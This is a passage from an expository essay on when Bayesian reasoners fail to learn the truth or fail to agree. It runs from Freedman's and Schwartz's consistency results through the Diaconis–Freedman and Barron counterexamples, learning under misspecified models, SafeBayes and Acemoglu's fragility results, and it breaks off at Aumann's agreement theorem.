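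The theorem shows that, for the typical pair, the expected posterior probability of any open region of possible distributions, however small and however far from the truth, comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again as the data accumulate. The reasoner is nearly certain of one thing at one sample size and of something incompatible at another. According to Error Statistics' *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013), the statistician Larry Wasserman thought nobody had yet adequately answered the theorem.

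### Schwartz's condition

By then, Lorraine Schwartz had found a condition that rules out these failures. In *On Bayes Procedures* (1965), which was in press when she died, she measured closeness by KL divergence instead of comparing probabilities one at a time. Her theorem has two requirements.

1. For every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is less than ε.
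2. Some statistical test can tell the truth apart from all the hypotheses outside a given neighbourhood of it, with error probabilities that go to zero uniformly over those hypotheses.

Then the posterior probability of the neighbourhood goes to 1, almost surely under the true distribution. For the infinite die, with neighbourhoods defined by the first k probabilities, the test always exists, so only the requirement on the prior needs to be checked.

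The proof compares how fast two average likelihoods fall, both measured relative to the likelihood under the truth. For hypotheses within ε of the truth, the average eventually stays above e^(−nε), apart from a constant factor for their prior weight. For hypotheses outside the neighbourhood, the test ensures that the average falls at least as fast as e^(−nr) for some fixed r. Since ε can be smaller than r, the posterior probability outside the neighbourhood tends to zero, whatever the constant factor.

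The truncated copies fail this condition. Each gives probability zero to a possible outcome, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. The wrong answer's divergence is 2.2. The prior therefore gives no weight to hypotheses within a KL divergence of 2 from the truth, even though it gives weight to every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth.

The problem can arise without infinitely many faces. Schwartz gave an example with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1/2. At θ = 0 the observations are uniform between 0 and 1. At a small positive θ they are almost uniform, except that values below θ are very unlikely, with density e^(−1/(z + θ²)) at each such value z. The total variation distance from the uniform distribution is at most 2θ, so it goes to 0 as θ does. But if the truth is uniform, a value below θ turns up with probability θ, and each such value z lowers the log-likelihood of θ by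 1/(z + θ²). The average loss per observation is log(1 + 1/θ), which grows without limit as θ shrinks.

If the true value of θ is 0, the posterior converges to 0 under a uniform prior on θ, but not under a prior whose density falls extremely steeply as θ approaches 0. The uniform prior works because it leaves enough weight on values of θ smaller than every observation so far. It does not meet the KL condition, so that condition is sufficient for consistency but not necessary.

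### Priors that cannot be prejudiced about the tails

Freedman's own repair was a class of priors called tail-free. The simplest comes from breaking a stick of length 1. A random fraction S₁ of the stick is the probability of rolling a 1, a random fraction S₂ of what remains is the probability of a 2, and so on. The fractions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

This prior turns the infinite die into a series of coins. The fraction S₅, for instance, is the probability that a roll is 5, given that it is at least 5. Because the fractions are independent, only rolls of 5 or more carry information about S₅, and the reasoner learns it as they would learn the bias of a coin. If the truth is geometric with parameter 1/4, every coin has a bias of 1/4, and the reasoner learns each one separately. The reasoner's opinions about the tail can't interfere with what they learn about the early numbers.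 Freedman proved that such priors are consistent whatever the truth is.

Freedman also let the reasoner choose any joint opinion about the first N probabilities and use stick-breaking only for the rest. So every prior has a fully consistent prior arbitrarily close to it. By the 1965 construction, every prior also has one arbitrarily close that becomes certain of a falsehood. So if a person can state an opinion about an infinite die only to finite precision, the statement doesn't determine whether that person would learn from the data.

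Mixing good priors can also produce a bad one. Freedman and Diaconis showed in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1983) that the posterior may be inconsistent if the prior combines a tail-free prior with a lump of probability on one distribution. Such priors are common in hypothesis testing, where the lump represents a theory that might be exactly true. The earlier prior that gave half its weight to a fair coin also has this form, though it is harmless for a coin.

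### Estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution

Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 example starts from an ordinary statistical problem. Someone measures a quantity θ repeatedly, and each measurement is

Xᵢ = θ + εᵢ,

where the errors εᵢ are independent and come from an unknown distribution symmetric about zero. The task is to find θ. The prior for θ is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. The error distribution also needs a prior, and for this Diaconis and Freedman used a Dirichlet prior, as the statistician Siddhartha Dalal had recommended for problems of this kind.

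A Dirichlet prior consists of a base distribution, the reasoner's guess at the unknown distribution, and a number that works like a count of imaginary observations supporting that guess. The sceptic's one imaginary head and eight imaginary tails are a Dirichlet prior for a coin. Here the base is the Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²) and whose tails are much heavier than a bell curve's. Diaconis and Freedman made the errors symmetric by averaging each distribution drawn from the prior with its mirror image.

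The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every symmetric distribution, but the distributions it generates are discrete, and a sample from one of them tends to repeat exact values. Measurements from a smooth density never repeat. The model treats each new value as a fresh draw from the base distribution, so when all the values are new, much of the posterior behaves as if the errors were known to be Cauchy. For some true error densities, this part comes to dominate the estimate of θ, and the prior's apparent flexibility is lost.

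A sketch by Diaconis and Freedman shows what goes wrong next. Suppose the true centre is 0 and every error is either +a or −a, with equal probability. Under the Cauchy assumption, the average log-likelihood lost per observation by a proposed centre t is, up to a constant,

H(t) = E log(1 + (X − t)²) = ½ log[(1 + (a − t)²)(1 + (a + t)²)].

The product in square brackets equals 1 + 2a² + 2t² + (a² − t²)². If a is greater than 1, this product is smallest when t² = a² − 1 and has a local maximum at the true centre, t = 0. With a = 3, the best-fitting centres are ±√8, or about ±2.83. H is log 10 at the true centre and log 6 at the wrong ones, so the log-likelihood per observation is on average about 0.51 higher at each wrong centre than at the true one. After 100 observations split evenly between +3 and −3, the Cauchy likelihood is about 10²² times higher at either wrong centre than at the true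 one.

The split will rarely be exactly even, and a small imbalance decides which of the wrong centres the reasoner believes in. Each observation by which the +3s outnumber the −3s adds about 3.5 to the log odds on +2.83 against −2.83. If 52 of the 100 observations are +3 and 48 are −3, the odds on +2.83 are more than a million to one. As the data accumulate, the lead changes sides infinitely often, and the reasoner keeps switching between near-certainty in one wrong centre and near-certainty in the other. The sample mean of the same 100 observations is 0.12, and it converges to the true centre, 0.

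Data that took only two values would contain repeats, which would affect the posterior under a Dirichlet prior, so the sketch covers only the Cauchy part of the posterior. Diaconis and Freedman therefore smoothed the two points into a density with three humps, the tallest at 0. They proved that for some densities of this kind, the Bayes estimate from a large sample is near γ or −γ, each with probability about one half, for some nonzero γ. The sample mean and median would both converge to the centre of such a density. The technical argument is in a companion paper, *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986).

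The failure occurs only with particular combinations of prior and truth. The Cauchy-based estimate is consistent if the error density rises to a single peak and then falls. Using a bell curve as the base would also have avoided the failure in the sketch, since the loss would then be (a² + t²)/2 plus a constant, which is smallest at t = 0. But the reasoner would have to know this in advance, and the Cauchy is usually considered a safe choice because its heavy tails keep a few extreme measurements from shifting the estimate far.

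One recent fix abandons conditionalisation. A Bayesian posterior is the distribution that best balances fit to the data against KL divergence from the prior, a divergence that can be infinite. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) replaces KL divergence with a bounded divergence, which limits the penalty for moving away from the prior, and illustrates the benefit with the 1986 example. Doob's theorem and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem do not apply to reasoners who update this way.

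### Finding the truth and agreeing with everyone

So far these are failures to find the truth. Diaconis and Freedman also proved a theorem that turns them into failures to agree.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not help here, because it requires absolute continuity and two different Dirichlet priors are usually mutually singular. Diaconis and Freedman therefore used a weaker form of agreement called weak-star merging. Roughly, two reasoners merge in this sense if their expected values converge for every quantity that depends continuously on future observations. For an infinite die, reasoners who merge in this sense also merge weakly, but they need not merge strongly.

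The theorem applies when different parameter values give different distributions and small changes in either correspond to small changes in the other. Under these conditions, a prior μ is consistent at every parameter value if and only if every Bayesian, whatever their prior ν, is certain that their forecasts will merge with those of a reasoner who holds μ.

The proof in one direction is short. Suppose μ is consistent, so that its holder will find the truth whatever it is. By Doob's theorem, the holder of ν is certain of finding it too. If both find the truth, their opinions end up close together.

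For the other direction, suppose every Bayesian expects to merge with the holder of μ. One of these Bayesians is certain of a particular parameter value and never changes their forecasts. If that value is the true one, merging with this person means converging to the truth. The same argument applies to every value, so μ is consistent at all of them.

The location problem shows that, without consistency, two reasoners can apply the same rule to the same data and never come to agree. Suppose one uses the Cauchy base, the other uses the bell curve, and both see the same endless stream of measurements from the three-humped density. The second settles on the centre, while the first swings between two wrong answers, even though both give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth.

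Diaconis and Freedman were writing partly for people like Savage, who reject the idea of a true parameter and so do not care whether beliefs converge to one. The theorem gives them a reason to care, because if a prior is inconsistent, some coherent person does not expect to come to agree with someone who holds it. Diaconis held the subjective view himself, and he and Freedman recommended a check that suits it. Before seeing any data, a person makes up a data set, computes the posterior that would follow, and asks whether it is acceptable. Someone who tried this with measurements from the three-humped density would see the posterior swinging and change the prior.

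### Would anyone use such a prior?

Diaconis and Freedman paraphrased the Bayesian reply to the 1963 example as "nobody would ever use a prior like that". The 1986 example was meant to answer this reply by using a prior that practising Bayesians had proposed.

Some objected that the new example was also unfair, since a Dirichlet prior generates only discrete distributions and the true density was continuous. Diaconis and Freedman answered that the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true density, which is the usual meaning of allowing for it. They added that the prior gives probability zero to each particular distribution, so after any failure a critic can always find a feature that separates the truth from the distributions the prior favoured. In a comment published with their paper, Andrew Barron blamed the Dirichlet prior, arguing that it was a poor choice because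 its likelihood is exponentially smaller than that of any model with independent observations.

People still make this choice. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes a mistake Linero came across as a reviewer. An analyst wants to estimate an unknown continuous distribution P₀ using a Dirichlet prior with base H, but does not know how many imaginary observations, α, the guess H should count for. The natural Bayesian step is to put a prior on α and update it with the data.

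The data shift the reasoner's beliefs about α in the wrong direction. For a given α, the posterior after N observations is centred on a mixture that gives H weight α/(α + N) and the observed data the rest. Repeated values are likely when α is small, so a sample without repeats is evidence that α is large. Continuous data never repeat, so each new observation increases the reasoner's trust in the guess. The outcome depends on how much probability the prior on α gives to very large values.

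| Prior on α | What the posterior for the distribution converges to |
|---|---|
| Half of a bell curve | The truth, P₀ |
| Exponential with mean 1 | About 68% P₀ and 32% H |
| Half of a Cauchy distribution | H, the original guess |

In the middle case, α grows to about 0.47 imaginary observations for every real one, so the initial guess keeps its share of the mixture however much data arrives. In the last case, α grows like the square of the sample size, and the reasoner ends up back at the initial guess with complete confidence. All three priors on α look like reasonable ways to express ignorance, and in each case the prior on P has no gaps if H has none. Linero notes that a more elaborate model, which spreads each discrete point into a smooth curve, does not have this problem.

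### Barron's counterexample and the argument from tailoring

Another reply is to accept Schwartz's condition and ask what can still go wrong when a prior satisfies it. With continuous data, Schwartz's theorem ensures that the reasoner's probability for any fixed interval converges to the true value. It does not ensure that the reasoner learns the density, because a density that oscillates very fast can give every sizeable interval nearly the right probability while still being far from the true density. Statisticians who want to know whether the reasoner learns the density use a stricter measure of closeness, the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities point by point.

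In 1988 Barron constructed a prior that meets Schwartz's condition but still fails in this stricter sense. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the prior goes to a family of smooth densities with a parameter θ, which equals 0 at the truth and has a prior density proportional to e^(−1/θ). The other half goes to rough densities. For each positive integer N, Barron divided the interval into 2N² equal pieces and, for every way of choosing half of them, included the density that equals 2 on the chosen pieces and 0 on the others. He gave each N a total weight proportional to 1/N² and split it equally among its densities.

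Every rough density wrongly gives zero probability to half of the interval. But after n observations, some rough densities cover all n points, and these have a likelihood of 2ⁿ where the truth has 1. When the pieces are small enough that almost all the points fall in different ones, about one rough density in 2ⁿ does this. The higher likelihood and the rarity cancel, so the average likelihood of the rough half is close to that of the truth, apart from a factor proportional to 1/n because N must be large. The average likelihood of the smooth half falls to about e^(−2√n) infinitely often, because its prior puts so little weight near θ = 0. At n = 100, the first figure is several million times the second, up to a constant. So the posterior probability of the rough densities comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again, although every one of them is far from the truth.

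Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, point out that this is the only known failure of its kind and try to explain why. They consider models in which no hypothesis that keeps any posterior weight can fit the data better than the truth does by more than a fixed exponential factor. They prove that in such a model, a prior that satisfies Schwartz's condition can fail in the Hellinger sense only if the posterior keeps returning to hypotheses that fit the data exponentially better than the truth does. If those hypotheses fit better by a factor of about e^(γn), their combined prior probability must be about e^(−γn). In Barron's example γ is log 2, so the factor is 2ⁿ and the prior probability is about one in 2ⁿ.

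Bariletto and Walker argue that nobody could build such a balance into a prior without knowing the true distribution, because which hypotheses fit the data better than the truth depends on what the truth is. They support this by showing that Barron's prior is consistent at every density in the model except the uniform one, which the rough densities imitate. The balance itself is proved, but their claim that it cannot arise by accident is a judgement. It is persuasive because nobody has found another example in more than thirty years.

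### What remains for models with many parameters

Bariletto and Walker's result applies only to priors that meet Schwartz's condition, which Freedman's priors, the location example and Linero's example all violate. Someone estimating a density should therefore check that condition, which requires more than a prior without gaps. The check has to cover every distribution that might be the truth, because the KL divergence depends on the true distribution, which the reasoner does not know.

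Diaconis and Freedman fully accept the reply that the bad set has prior probability zero, provided the statistician really has a sharp prior and believes it. They say such a person should apply Bayes' rule and regard failure on a set of probability zero as "an irrelevant nuisance". But they object that hardly anyone has such a prior when there are many parameters. People have a rough idea of a few quantities and fill in the rest with whatever makes the calculation easy.

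With few parameters, the filling-in does little harm because the data overwhelm it. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which brought the sceptic and the optimist together, requires a smooth model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, and it fails even in very simple models with infinitely many. In high-dimensional problems, Diaconis and Freedman warn, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". In their opinion, the swings of the location example would also appear in large finite samples if the number of parameters was large, but they left the finite case for later work.

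The reply about probability zero has a further weakness when there are two reasoners, because it relies on one person's prior. Diaconis and Freedman observe that a set of parameters can be large under one prior and small under another. With infinitely many parameters, two priors that express roughly the same opinions may even be mutually singular. The truths that one reasoner dismisses as negligible can then be exactly those that the other expects. Each is certain of learning the truth, but whether they will ever agree depends on details of their priors that neither chose deliberately.

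## 1966–2021: Learning when every hypothesis considered is false

Freedman, Schwartz and Diaconis mostly studied reasoners whose priors give some probability to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth. A reasoner can also consider only false hypotheses, as people often do when they fit a simple formula to complicated data. In the 1960s the statistician Robert Berk worked out what such a reasoner comes to believe.

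### The least bad hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses called the asymptotic carrier. When the observations are independent draws from one true distribution, these are the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from it.

The reason is the law of large numbers, as in Savage's argument. Suppose the true distribution gives an observation x the probability p*(x), and hypothesis θ gives it p_θ(x). As the data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of θ per observation approaches

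E[log p_θ(X)] = E[log p*(X)] − KL(θ),

where E is the average under the truth and KL(θ) is the divergence of θ from the truth. The term E[log p*(X)] is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when the reasoner compares two of them:

log odds on θ against θ′ ≈ log prior odds + n × [KL(θ′) − KL(θ)].

The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. Savage's calculation is the case where KL(θ) is zero. Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so the probability of the favoured hypothesis approaches 1 whether it is true or merely less false than the others.

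A reasoner does not always converge on the hypothesis that looks closest to the truth. If a coin's bias is 0.1 and the reasoner considers only 0.01 and 0.25, the nearer number is 0.01, but the reasoner becomes certain of 0.25 because its KL divergence is smaller, 0.07 against 0.14. A coin with bias 0.01 would hardly ever produce as many heads as the reasoner sees.

Berk also showed that several hypotheses can tie, and that the posterior then need not settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates this with a fair coin and a reasoner who considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. The odds on 0.8 against 0.2 are 4 raised to the power of heads minus tails. After 100 tosses, heads and tails differ by ten or more in over a third of cases, which makes the odds at least a million to one for one hypothesis or the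 other. The reasoner therefore swings between the two forever, as in Diaconis and Freedman's location problem.

Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gave conditions under which the posterior concentrates on a single point. They hold under mild assumptions for exponential models, a family that includes coins with a continuous range of biases. The reasoner with a flat prior between 0 and 1/2 who watched a coin of bias 0.65 and settled just below 1/2 was an example, since 1/2 was the closest value to 0.65 that the prior allowed.

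### Two agents and a fair coin

Suppose now that two agents watch the same fair coin. Agent A considers only the biases 0.3 and 0.6, and agent B considers only 0.4 and 0.7. Each starts at even odds. The KL divergence of a bias q from a fair coin is −½ ln[4q(1 − q)], which gives:

| Bias | KL divergence from a fair coin | Who considers it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.087 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | A |
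| 0.7 | 0.087 | B |

A head doubles A's odds on 0.6 and a tail multiplies them by 4/7, so the log odds rise by about 0.067 per toss on average. After 1,000 tosses their expected value is about 67, with a standard deviation of 20, and odds of e⁶⁷ are about 10²⁹ to one. B's calculation is the same with heads and tails exchanged, so A is sure that the bias is 0.6 and B is sure that it is 0.4.

Both agents conditionalised correctly on the same data, and the gap of 0.2 between their forecasts is permanent. Before the first toss, A's forecast of heads was 0.45 and B's was 0.55, so the evidence has doubled the gap and reversed its direction. Different prior odds would only have delayed this. An agent who started at a million to one against the hypothesis it ends up favouring would need about 200 tosses to overcome those odds. If A won on heads and B on tails, each would now expect to win 60% of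 the time.

A and B move apart for any coin whose long-run share of heads is between 0.447 and 0.553, not just a fair one, because A comes to favour 0.6 whenever the share is above 0.447 and B comes to favour 0.4 whenever it is below 0.553. Outside that range, both choose their higher value or both choose their lower one, and they end up 0.1 apart.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which assumes absolute continuity. That assumption fails here because A is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 0.3 or 0.6, and B is certain that it will be neither. QuantEcon proves that in such cases the distance between the two forecasts of the whole future stays at 1, however many observations arrive. Doob's theorem applies to each agent separately, so each was certain beforehand that it would learn the coin's true bias.

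### Conditions for larger model classes

With two hypotheses, the law of large numbers is enough to show where the posterior concentrates. With infinitely many, it still applies to each hypothesis separately, but some bad ones may fit a particular sample unusually well. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, gave conditions that control this. Their conditions use a sequence of distances εₙ that shrinks to zero slowly enough for nεₙ² to grow without limit. Apart from some technical assumptions, they require two things.

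1. The prior must give a probability of at least e^(−Lnεₙ²), for some constant L, to hypotheses that fit nearly as well as the best one. Their average log-likelihood must fall short of the best by no more than εₙ², and the mean square of the shortfall must be equally small.
2. The class must not be too large. For every ε above εₙ, no more than e^(nεₙ²) convex sets should be needed to cover the hypotheses between ε and 2ε away from the best one, and data must be able to rule out each set at an exponential rate. A convex set contains every mixture of its members.

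The posterior then concentrates on hypotheses within a constant multiple of εₙ of the best one. The requirement on the prior corresponds to Schwartz's condition, with the best available hypothesis in place of the truth.

These conditions cover some useful cases. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who estimates an unknown curve while wrongly assuming bell-shaped errors can still find the right curve. But the second requirement is stricter than its counterpart for a true model, because the data must also rule out any mixtures in a convex set that lie outside the model class.

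### A regression that misses the best model

Mixtures cause the trouble in the experiments in the published version of Grünwald and van Ommen (2017). The task is regression, predicting a number Y from other measured numbers, called covariates. In the main experiment, Y is one tenth of the sum of the first four covariates, plus noise. The reasoner considers models that use the first p covariates, for every p from 0 to 50, puts more prior weight on small p, and uses standard priors for everything else.

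Every model in the class assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, which is false. A fair coin flip determines whether each observation is "easy", with Y and every covariate exactly 0, or ordinary, with a noise variance of 1/20. Averaged over both kinds, the variance is 1/40. The class contains a hypothesis with the right formula for predicting Y and the right average variance. This hypothesis also has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, so by Berk's argument we would expect the posterior to settle on it.

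In Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations, Bayesian inference performed poorly at ordinary sample sizes. Over 30 runs, its average squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until about 100 observations. The posterior favoured models with too many covariates and was overconfident about its accuracy. Performance eventually recovered, but more slowly when the class allowed 100 covariates instead of 50. When they made the noise uniform, so that the class contained the truth, the same method performed excellently and the extra covariates made no difference.

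The failure comes from averaging the forecasts of many hypotheses. At an easy point all the covariates are 0, so hypotheses with different coefficients predict nearly the same Y, while elsewhere their predictions scatter. A mixture of many hypotheses with small noise and badly wrong coefficients therefore gives a narrow forecast at the easy points and a wide one everywhere else. The data follow the same pattern, which no single hypothesis in the class can match. The mixture gets a better logarithmic score than the best single hypothesis, so Bayes' rule gives its members high posterior weight although each of them is bad. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

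Their remedy is to learn more slowly, by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is ordinary conditionalisation, and with η = 0 the reasoner learns nothing. Their SafeBayes procedure tries a range of values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and adds up the expected loss from predicting each data point with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then picks the value with the smallest total, which penalises a posterior whose hypotheses predict well only in combination. In an example with polynomial curves it chose about 0.4. Choosing η by Bayesian methods did not work, because those methods also reward good predictions by the mixture.

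SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes under the false assumption and, in most cases, only slightly worse under the true one. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that it fails on some misspecified problems. They call their data "evilly chosen", and the effect shrinks but remains when the easy points vary a little. Their experiments cannot prove that the posterior would fail forever with an unlimited number of covariates, but Grünwald and John Langford had already proved such a result for a more artificial classification problem. So a Bayesian with a large class of false models may not reach even Berk's least bad hypothesis in any reasonable time, and two reasoners who share such a class cannot rely on both reaching it.

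### Agents who are unsure what the evidence means

A and B disagree because each has ruled out the truth. Agents who rule out nothing can also disagree for ever if they are unsure how the evidence bears on the question. Liang distinguishes this case, model uncertainty, from misspecification. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, analyse model uncertainty for two agents who see the same public signals.

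In the simplest version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the world is in state A or state B, and each signal is a or b. Given the state, the signals are independent, and each is a with a fixed probability. In the standard model, the agents know this probability for each state. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each agent instead has a prior density over the probability, f_A for state A and f_B for state B, and both densities are assumed to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1.

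After many signals, the share of a settles at some value ρ. The likelihood of the data in state A is an average over all the probabilities that a might have, weighted by f_A, and as the sample grows only values very near ρ contribute. The same holds for B. The ratio of the two likelihoods therefore tends to f_B(ρ)/f_A(ρ), and if the agent's prior probabilities for the states are π_A and π_B, the limiting probability of A is

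1 / [1 + (π_B/π_A) × f_B(ρ)/f_A(ρ)].

This limit is almost never 0 or 1, so an infinite amount of data leaves some doubt, and the agents' priors continue to matter.

One of their illustrations concerns a country that may have a secret nuclear weapons programme, where inspectors test sites for radioactive residue. Suppose Analyst 1 expects 75% of tests to be positive if there is a programme and 25% if there isn't, while Analyst 2 expects 77% and 23%. Each is 99% confident that their figure for each state is right to within half a percentage point. They spread the remaining 1% evenly over all possible shares, in case the tests do not work as expected. Analyst 1 begins with a probability of 1/3 that there is a programme, and Analyst 2 with 2/3. The limiting formula gives these final probabilities:

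| Long-run share of positive tests | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

If 75% of tests are positive, Analyst 1 sees the rate expected from a programme and becomes sure there is one. Analyst 2 can explain that rate only by supposing that the tests do not work as expected. The result is then no evidence either way, so Analyst 2 returns to the prior of 2/3. Whatever the tests show, the analysts' probabilities end up at least a third apart. Before any tests, each analyst is 99% sure of learning the truth and nearly as sure that the other will not.

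Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies here because neither analyst rules out anything the other allows. Their forecasts of future tests merge, but they never agree on whether there is a programme, which the tests alone cannot settle. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people usually care more about an underlying fact like this than about the next signal. For example, economists judging a policy want to know what it will do rather than what the next study will report.

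The disagreement can take a long time to appear. If 750 of the first 1,000 tests are positive, both analysts are more than 99.9% sure that there is a programme, because a sample of that size is too small to distinguish 75% from 77%. After 15,000 positives in 20,000 tests, the sample is large enough, and Analyst 2's probability is back at 2/3. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this in general. If the agents would agree under the standard model, their beliefs stay close for any chosen length of time before diverging, provided their uncertainty about the signals is small enough.

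Their main theorem is that for every standard model, even one in which both agents expect exactly the same frequencies, some vanishingly small uncertainty about the signals makes both agents nearly certain of lasting disagreement. The theorem does not imply that every small uncertainty has this effect. The effect depends heavily on the tails of the densities, meaning how fast they fall away from the expected value.

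Suppose the analysts start at even odds on whether there is a programme. Analyst 1 expects 80% positive tests with a programme and 20% without, while Analyst 2 expects 60% and 40%. The share turns out to be 80%, which convinces Analyst 1. It is 20 points above Analyst 2's prediction with a programme and 40 points above the prediction without one. If Analyst 2's probability density for the share is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, an error of 40 points is e²⁴ times less probable than one of 20, so Analyst 2 also becomes sure of the programme. If the density instead falls off as the inverse square of the distance from its centre, the larger error is only four times less probable, however narrow the density is around its centre, and Analyst 2's probability of a programme rises only to 0.8.

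In general, let y be the gap between the frequencies the two agents expect in the same state, and x the gap between what one expects in one state and the other expects in the other state. If the densities fall off like distance to the power −α, the likelihood ratio tends to (x/y)^(−α), which is above zero, so disagreement survives. If the tails are exponentially thin, the ratio tends to zero and the agents agree. Heavy tails arise naturally when agents doubt their own margin of error, because a bell curve with uncertain variance has them. But with power-law densities, the lasting disagreement shrinks to zero as the gap between the agents' expected frequencies does. Large, permanent disagreement between agents with almost identical expectations needs densities more like those of the first pair of analysts.

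### Different wrong models

Economists have also studied groups of people who misread evidence in different ways. In *Learning With Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, Bohren and Hauser (2021) give a criterion for what such people come to believe and conditions for what they call entrenched disagreement. Their working paper, *Social Learning with Model Misspecification* (2018), covers the case of two possible states and a long line of people who act in turn. Each person sees a private signal, some public signals and what everyone before them did. Some overreact to signals, some lean towards a state they prefer, and some misjudge how others reason.

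Bohren and Hauser test whether beliefs can settle at a particular outcome by calculating the average change in each type's log odds when beliefs are already close to it. If the log odds move towards the outcome on average, beliefs can stay there. The calculation is the same as for A and B, except that the evidence now includes other people's actions, and what those actions reveal depends on current beliefs. They only need to check the outcomes at which every type is certain of one state or the other, and the criterion determines which of these can occur.

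For example, the coin might have two possible states, "heads-heavy" and "tails-heavy". A thinks the probability of heads is 0.6 for a heads-heavy coin and 0.3 for a tails-heavy one, while B thinks the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. If the coin is fair, A becomes convinced that it is heads-heavy and B that it is tails-heavy. If the probability of heads is 0.65, both correctly conclude that the coin is heads-heavy, although neither has the right number.

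Bohren and Hauser prove that people whose models are all close enough to correct almost surely learn the right state, even when their models differ. This is reassuring, because small errors could have added up over an infinite sequence. But the result depends on the setting. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) contrasts it with work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, who found that even slight misunderstandings of other people's preferences or types can badly damage learning. Bohren and Hauser attribute the difference to the infinite number of states in Frick, Iijima and Ishii's model.

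Small errors do no harm in Bohren and Hauser's model, but small uncertainties can prevent agreement in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, because agents in the two models treat surprises differently. An agent with fixed figures for each state attributes any odd frequency to chance and moves towards whichever state fits it better, so two agents with nearly the same figures move towards the same state. If the two analysts had been certain of their 75% and 77%, any share of positive tests above one half would have convinced both that there was a programme. Allowing for the possibility that the tests were faulty made them more reasonable, but it also removed the guarantee that they would agree.

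### Would a capable agent notice?

A natural reply to the example of A and B is that no capable reasoner would behave like this. If the bias were 0.6, 1,000 tosses would give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of 15.5. A result of 500 is more than six standard deviations below that, and the chance of 500 or fewer heads is about one in ten billion. A statistician in A's position would stop trusting both hypotheses and consider others. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly call it unappealing that agents in the standard model never question their assumptions, however badly the data fit.

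The reply is right about this example, and a very small prior on other biases would have avoided the problem. Suppose A had given a millionth of the prior to a uniform spread over all biases. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the likelihood of that spread is about 29 million times that of a bias of 0.6, so its posterior probability is about 98%. If B had done the same, both would now forecast about 0.5. They would also have agreed if each had allowed just the biases between their own two candidates, since both ranges contain 0.5.

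But in both versions the agents widened their priors before seeing the data, so they were never certain of anything false. The reply concerns an agent who starts with two hypotheses, sees that neither fits the data, and then adds more. Conditionalisation cannot add them, because a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero. The theorems of Doob, Berk, and Blackwell and Dubins do not cover this step, so they do not show that two agents who take it will add similar hypotheses. Other theories do cover it. Bohren and Hauser mention Pietro Ortoleva's 2012 axioms for an agent who switches models after seeing something it had thought sufficiently improbable. Whether such agents come to agree depends on which models they switch to, and the data only partly determine that. For example, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses fit a fair coin, but they also fit a coin whose probability of heads drifted from 0.3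 to 0.7 during the tosses. The order of the results can distinguish the two, provided both agents think to look at it.

People who check their model may also keep a wrong one. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba studies decision-makers who compare their model with rivals as the data come in. According to *Essays on Learning in Economic Theory*, they switch only when a rival fits the data sufficiently better. Ba finds that some wrong models persist even when the rival is correct and the data are infinite. Whether a wrong model can persist depends on how accurately it predicts the outcomes the decision-maker ends up seeing, and on how tightly its prior is concentrated around them.

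Accuracy on observed outcomes is a weak test when the agent's own choices determine what it observes. A shopkeeper who wrongly believes that sales collapse above a price of £10 never charges more, and sales at £10 match the prediction exactly. A tight prior can also make a false model harder to reject, because a more flexible model spreads its probability over many possibilities that do not occur. If 510 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the likelihood under an exactly fair coin is about 21 times that under a model with a uniform prior over all biases, even if the true bias is 0.51. With enough tosses of that coin, the data would favour the flexible model, but the shopkeeper's sales figures will never provide evidence against the belief about higher prices.

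Checking forecasts against data cannot help the two analysts either. Each already allows for every possible share of positive tests, and their forecasts converge on the share that occurs. Neither will see a mismatch that could lead them to revise their model, and they still disagree about whether the programme exists.

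## 1976–2026: Agreement by exchanging opinions instead of sharing data

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two reasoners who start with the same prior but see different data, the reverse of the case Blackwell and Dubins studied. If the probabilities they assign to an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then those probabilities must be equal, even if neither reasoner knows what evidence the other has.

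| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Same prior | They agree at once | Aumann: they agree once their opinions are common knowledge |
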